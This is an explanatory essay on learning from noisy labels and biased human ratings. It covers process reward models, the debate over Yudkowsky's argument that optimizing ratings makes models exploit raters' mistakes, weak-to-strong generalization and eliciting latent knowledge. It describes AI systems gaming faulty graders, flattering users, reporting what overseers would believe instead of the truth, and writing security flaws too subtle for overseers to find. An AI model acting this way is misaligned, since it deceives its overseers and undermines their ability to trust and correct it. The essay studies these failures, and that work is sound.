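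The dispute is unresolved, but in all three explanations, the model benefits from something it had before the noisy training. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* discusses a group of papers that question whether this kind of training adds abilities. The same doubt applies to much of the evidence that noisy rewards are harmless, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. A model that already knows the rule can do well despite bad feedback, as Burns and colleagues' student models did, but that doesn't show that the feedback could have taught the rule.

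### Grading each step

A policy can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so some developers use a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. Expert labels for individual steps are expensive, and according to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of those in PRM800K, a well-known dataset, are wrong.

In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model entirely on cheap, unreliable labels. The task was to predict whether switching off one gene changes the activity of another. A language model wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning, and each step was labeled in two ways. Language models judged the step directly, after seeing different background information. Other models continued the reasoning from that step several times, and the step counted as correct if at least half of the attempts reached the right answer. A majority vote combined the labels.

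Chan and colleagues then rated each label by how well its sources agreed on that step and on the 20 most similar steps. They used these ratings to choose a balanced set of examples and to leave out some labels during training. They report that the resulting model was competitive despite being trained on fewer labelled steps.

Both ratings should help to find scattered mistakes, but a faulty biological argument that all the sources accept would get the highest reliability rating.

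Such mistakes matter more once a policy trains on the scores. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 43% of the reward a policy had gained from a process reward model disappeared when the researchers reworded the policy's answers, so much of the gain had come from style. In another, training a small model with a process reward model's scores for whole answers as the reward lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%. The researchers avoided this drop by using the process reward model only on problems where every attempt had failed, because the small model could then no longer gain from exploiting its mistakes on problems it could solve.

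## What the evidence means for teaching a model human values

Human values have no answer key, so a model has to learn them mostly from people's judgements. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently powerful system trained this way would kill the people who rate it. The argument has four steps:

1. Raters make regular, predictable mistakes.
2. The best predictor of their ratings therefore predicts the mistakes along with the sound judgements.
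3. Such a predictor gives undeservedly high scores to whatever tends to mislead raters.
4. A system that maximizes the predicted ratings seeks out exactly those things.

Policies trained with faulty graders already exploit the graders' mistakes on a small scale, for example by writing "python" because the grader accepts any answer that contains the word. It is less clear whether a model trained on human feedback will learn to predict that feedback as accurately as possible, including its mistakes. It might instead learn the intended rule and either ignore the mistakes or memorize them as exceptions.

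### The challenge from label noise

Zack Davis raises this doubt in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between the invented characters Doomimir, who argues much like Yudkowsky, and Simplicia, who is more hopeful about current methods. Simplicia finds the argument plausible "as philosophy" but can't reconcile it with the results of Rolnick and colleagues, whose networks learned to read handwritten digits from 20 noisy labels for every correct one. Simplicia asks why biased ratings would cause extinction and not just a small loss of quality, if the right label only has to be slightly more common than any wrong one.

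Simplicia's other example is clock arithmetic. Networks learn the rule even though countless other functions fit the training sums and get new sums wrong. Simplicia therefore distrusts the argument that, because so few possible goals are good, training will miss human values. Doomimir replies that success in arithmetic depends on the particular data and training method and won't carry over to "goodness". Simplicia asks for evidence, but Doomimir is interrupted before giving any.

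In the comments, alignment researcher John Wentworth took over the part of Doomimir and offered Yudkowsky's argument as the missing answer. He pointed out that Rolnick and colleagues never let a wrong label become more common than the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. On this reading, the networks just learned the most common answer, while Yudkowsky's argument is about cases where most raters give the wrong one.

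Another commenter objected that a mistake can be regular without being in the majority. Labelling 20% of all 1s as 7s is an easily described error, but errors of this kind hardly reduced accuracy. Wentworth answered that the network had probably learned the error anyway. It would give a new 1 about a 20% chance of being a 7, but the experimenters counted only its top answer, which stays correct as long as more 1s are labelled 1 than 7. The commenter then pointed to results in which accuracy fell steadily while the right label was still the most common, which Wentworth's explanation doesn't predict. A shortage of correct examples might explain the decline, since Rolnick and colleagues' networks needed more correct examples as the noise increased.

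Nakkiran and Bansal's results with image classifiers support Wentworth on the main point. When 30% of the cats in the training data had the wrong label, the classifiers mislabelled about 30% of new cats, so a mistake in a minority of labels can appear even in the answers a network rates most likely. Such mistakes may appear more often in language models, which usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so a wrong answer with a 20% probability would appear about one time in five.

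One commenter added that the arrangement of the mistakes matters as well as their number. Suppose someone replaces a third of the cards in a deck of 0s with 1s. If the 1s are placed randomly, the best guess for any card is still 0. If every third card is a 1, a model can learn to guess the repeating pattern 0, 0, 1, and it will be wrong about a third of the original deck.

### How much students copy

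Burns and colleagues' experiments are a closer match for human feedback, because their weak supervisors made their own mistakes. Wentworth read rough figures off their charts to estimate how many of a student's errors came from its supervisor. For every 100 yes-or-no questions, the estimate was:

| | Student agrees with supervisor | Student disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (60 questions) | 54 right | 6 wrong |
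| Supervisor wrong (40 questions) | 28 wrong | 12 right |

The student gets 34 questions wrong, and on 28 of them it gives the supervisor's wrong answer. Wentworth concluded that copying was already the main obstacle to better performance, but later admitted that the analysis wasn't very careful.

The commenter who had defended the label-noise results replied that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often. Someone else objected that the figure of 28 reflects inability as well as copying, since some questions are hard for both models. A student about the same size as its supervisor gives very similar answers, but training it on correct labels would hardly have improved it.

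Comparing the student with its ceiling gives a rough correction. Suppose the same student would get 90 of the 100 questions right after training on correct labels. Even if all ten of its remaining mistakes were among the 28 errors, correct labels would have prevented the other 18. With a ceiling that high, the supervisor's mistakes would still explain more than half of the student's errors.

The trend with model size matters more than any single estimate, because the worry is about models far more capable than their overseers. EleutherAI, a research group, also found consistent weak-to-strong generalization on 21 language datasets, using models of half a billion and 8 billion weights, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend. Another commenter expected that stopping training early could usually keep larger students from getting worse. Whether it can depends on how fast models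 learn to predict errors compared with how fast they learn the task, and on how both speeds change with size. According to a November 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, a strong enough student will eventually learn the errors of a weak enough teacher.

### Predicting the rater, or judging as the rater does

Paul Christiano's 2015 essay *Two Kinds of Generalization*, which Davis summarizes in the comments, compares two systems that label videos. One predicts which label a person would choose. The other builds its own model of what videos show, roughly as a human brain does, and uses it to label them. The two may agree on ordinary videos. But suppose a video shows only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". The first system might label it an apple because it expects people to take the money. A powerful search for videos that the first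 system is sure to label as apples would find bribes like this one.

According to Christiano, a search for simple programs tends to find a system that predicts what a person would say, while a search for small circuits tends to find one that recognizes apples directly. A short program can run for an enormous number of steps, but a circuit needs a component for every step. Predicting what a person would say, including how that person reacts to bribes, probably takes more steps than recognizing an apple. A neural network with a fixed number of layers resembles a circuit in this respect, although a language model that writes out long reasoning can take many more steps.

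The same choice arises in the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in a 2021 report. In their example, a model controls a vault that holds a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A second component, the reporter, learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from answers that people gave after watching the camera. Training could produce either of two reporters:

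- A direct translator reports what the model has itself worked out about the diamond.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and reports that.

The translator and the human simulator fit the training data equally well as long as people judge every case correctly. If a thief later takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

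Systematic mistakes in the training answers can favor the human simulator over the translator. Occasional misclicks give neither reporter an advantage, because neither can predict which answers will be wrong. But if people consistently misjudge vaults with a picture in front of the camera, the human simulator matches their answers and the translator doesn't. Burns and colleagues tested a crude version of this problem by stating the supervisor's verdict in every prompt, and the student models learned to repeat it.

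#### Whether current training favours prediction

Wentworth and Davis disagreed about which kind of generalization real training produces. Wentworth thought raters' mistakes were easy to learn, and cited the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. People who trained language models on human feedback had also told Wentworth that larger models exploited raters' mistakes more. Davis replied that the robot hand had learned everything from ratings, while a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining. Developers then adjust it only a little, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Davis also noted Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that policy size made little difference to overoptimization.

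Wentworth countered that pretraining text also teaches a model how people go wrong, which should make their mistakes easier to exploit. The penalty also offers limited protection because, as another commenter explained, it mainly prevents outputs that the original model would almost never produce, and web text is full of threats and promises. Web text also contains plenty of flattery, so the penalty should do little to prevent flattering answers.

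Wentworth's most useful point was that studies using real people's ratings as the final test are the least able to detect mistakes that people share. Stiennon and colleagues found that heavy optimization made summaries worse, as judged by people. Those judgements could show where the reward model had departed from human opinion, but not where human opinion was wrong. Experiments with weak supervisors avoid this problem because the experimenters know the right answers.

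In an earlier dialogue with Eli Tyre, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Wentworth made a related distinction between a model having a concept and acting on it. Wentworth expected unlabelled text to be enough for a model to form a roughly human concept of happiness, but expected heavy training on ratings to make it pursue high ratings instead of happiness. On that view, experimenters who have found the correct answer inside image classifiers and language models haven't shown that those networks aim at it.

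### Counting errors in bits

Yudkowsky's claim that raters' errors are easy to describe can be made precise by counting bits. The numbers here are an illustration. Suppose that raters mark 100,000 outputs as good or bad and get 5,000 of them wrong. One way to describe all their labels is to state the intended rule and then list the outputs where the raters departed from it. The list has to pick out one set of 5,000 from all the possible sets, which takes

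log₂ C(100,000, 5,000) ≈ 28,600 bits

or about 5.7 bits per mistake. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If the mistakes are random, there is almost certainly no much shorter way to describe them. If they all fall on flattering outputs, one can describe flattery once and shorten the list.

| Where the 5,000 mistakes fall | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|
| Anywhere among the 100,000 outputs | 28,600 |
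| On 30% of 16,667 flattering outputs | 14,700 |
| On half of 10,000 flattering outputs | 10,000 |
| On all of 5,000 flattering outputs | 0 |

If describing what counts as flattering takes 1,000 bits, learning the pattern saves 12,900 bits in the second row and 27,600 in the last. In the second row, the raters label 70% of the flattering outputs correctly, but a good predictor of their labels would still learn the pattern. It would give each flattering output a 30% chance of a wrong label, as Wentworth suggested a network would do with 1s and 7s.

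More feedback from the same raters makes the pattern in their mistakes more worthwhile to learn. With 1,000 outputs and 50 mistakes, listing the mistakes takes about 280 bits, while describing flattery takes 1,000. With 100,000 outputs, describing flattery takes fewer bits in all three patterned cases.

The number of bits needed also depends on what the model has already learned. A pretrained model that has an internal feature for flattery needs far fewer than 1,000 bits to refer to it. It may need equally few to refer to the truth, but that doesn't remove the incentive to learn the errors, because both descriptions so far include the intended rule. A human simulator instead uses a single description of how the rater judges. This is the shorter option whenever it takes fewer bits than describing the intended rule and the errors separately.

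#### Why training need not find the shortest description

Training adjusts weights in small steps, so what a network learns depends on which features are strong and how long training lasts. It doesn't compare complete descriptions of the data and keep the shortest. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to fit 50,000 random labels with ten possible values each, which take about 166,000 bits to describe. The networks had plenty of weights, and nothing limited how much of that capacity they used.

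A network can also end training well short of the best predictor, as Burns and colleagues' student models did after brief training and Doshi and colleagues' arithmetic networks did under weight decay. Davis argues more generally in the comments that reasoning about the best possible program leaves out pretraining, regularization and early stopping, which seem to make a big difference.

Still, the count fits some results well, such as how quickly Burns and colleagues' student models learned mistakes that were all on the longest prompts.

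### Which human mistakes have a pattern

A rater's mistakes can have a cause and still be random relative to the information the model receives. A rater may make more mistakes late in the day, but the model doesn't receive the time of day, so it can't use it to predict them. If the tired rater also starts to prefer short answers, the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, because answer length is part of what it receives.

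A preference for sycophantic answers is among the best-documented patterns in overseers' mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) found that raters in existing human preference data were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models also sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A language model can easily recognize agreement with the user, and the bias affects any subject on which users have opinions.

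People also misjudge their own experience in consistent ways. In the dialogue with Tyre, Wentworth gives the example of a theme park visit, where queues might take up 95% of the time but only 30% of the memory. Wentworth also recalls research suggesting that people underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness and overestimate the lasting effect of a serious injury. If so, a model that learned from people's predictions of their own happiness would give bad advice about where to live.

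The hardest mistakes to study are those that raters can't notice. Wentworth lists several:

- Raters reward a false statement because they and the developers believe it.
- Raters reward detailed citations that nobody has time to check.
- Raters prefer a plan that works well at first and has terrible costs decades later, as leaded petrol did.

Another commenter imagines a very capable programming model whose overseers reward code that seems free of security flaws. Once the model can write flaws that they can't find, they will reward code with hidden flaws as much as secure code. These mistakes have a pattern, since they recur whenever a flaw is too subtle for the overseers to detect. A model that knows more than its overseers may be able to predict these mistakes.

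A biased reward model isn't necessarily catastrophic. Tyre asked why one that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be. Wentworth agreed that slight errors are harmless but said the reward model has to be roughly right everywhere. The danger is that human ratings are wildly wrong about some kinds of outcome, and that a powerful optimizer will find those outcomes. Tyre wasn't sure that unusual cases were the whole problem. Tyre had once tried to read as many pages a day as possible and ended up reading lighter books, so the measure failed in an ordinary situation after very mild optimization.

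### When there may be no single intended rule

In experiments with sums and digits, the experimenter can say what the intended rule is, but when a model is learning human values, people may disagree about whether a rating is a mistake at all. Suppose 60 of 100 raters find a joke acceptable and 40 find it cruel. A learner that follows the majority treats the 40 as noise, and majority votes or filters that drop disputed labels would also discard their view. That's an improvement if those raters were careless, but if they belonged to the group the joke is about, they may have noticed something the others missed. Maini and colleagues' image classifiers had a similar problem, because switching off the units that stored mistakes also removed some correct but unusual cases.

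Sometimes no scoring rule can represent what the raters want, even though none of them has made a mistake. Suppose three raters rank three answers:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a pattern known as Condorcet's paradox. A reward model has to give each answer a single score, and no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices gives all three answers the same score, as if the raters were indifferent. Collecting more ratings from the same people wouldn't change the result. Someone has to decide how to combine their preferences before there is a rule to learn.

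Tyre and Wentworth discuss a milder version of the problem, in which one person's concept is vague. Tyre suggests that a vague concept may be easier to teach because many precise versions of it would be acceptable. If a model sees a trillion varied examples of happy lives, the details they leave open may not matter. Tyre wouldn't mind if the model decided that happy people could be computer emulations, but would be horrified if it filled the world with beings that acted happy and felt nothing. The examples can therefore leave some details open, but they have to settle every one that matters, such as whether the beings have feelings.

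Wentworth replies that a concept can be vague in two ways. It may have a clear centre and blurred edges, in which case Tyre's approach could work. Or a word may cover several separate things, and the speaker may not know which one they mean. Wentworth imagines Alice asking for a "flurgle", which might be a chair, a petunia or a volcano. If Bob brings her a petunia, he may not have given her what she wanted. Happiness could be like this, since people's enjoyment at the time often doesn't match their satisfaction afterwards.

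OpenAI's work on weak supervision assumes that developers can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid the worst catastrophes before they settle philosophical questions about human values and how to combine them. A reader who quotes this assumption in comments on *OpenAI Superalignment Weak-to-Strong Generalization* objects that the AI researcher will probably have to settle those questions itself, and that its developers may be unable to tell whether it has done so correctly. Another reader replies that the AI may not need to settle them if people use it only for uncontroversial problems such as extending life.
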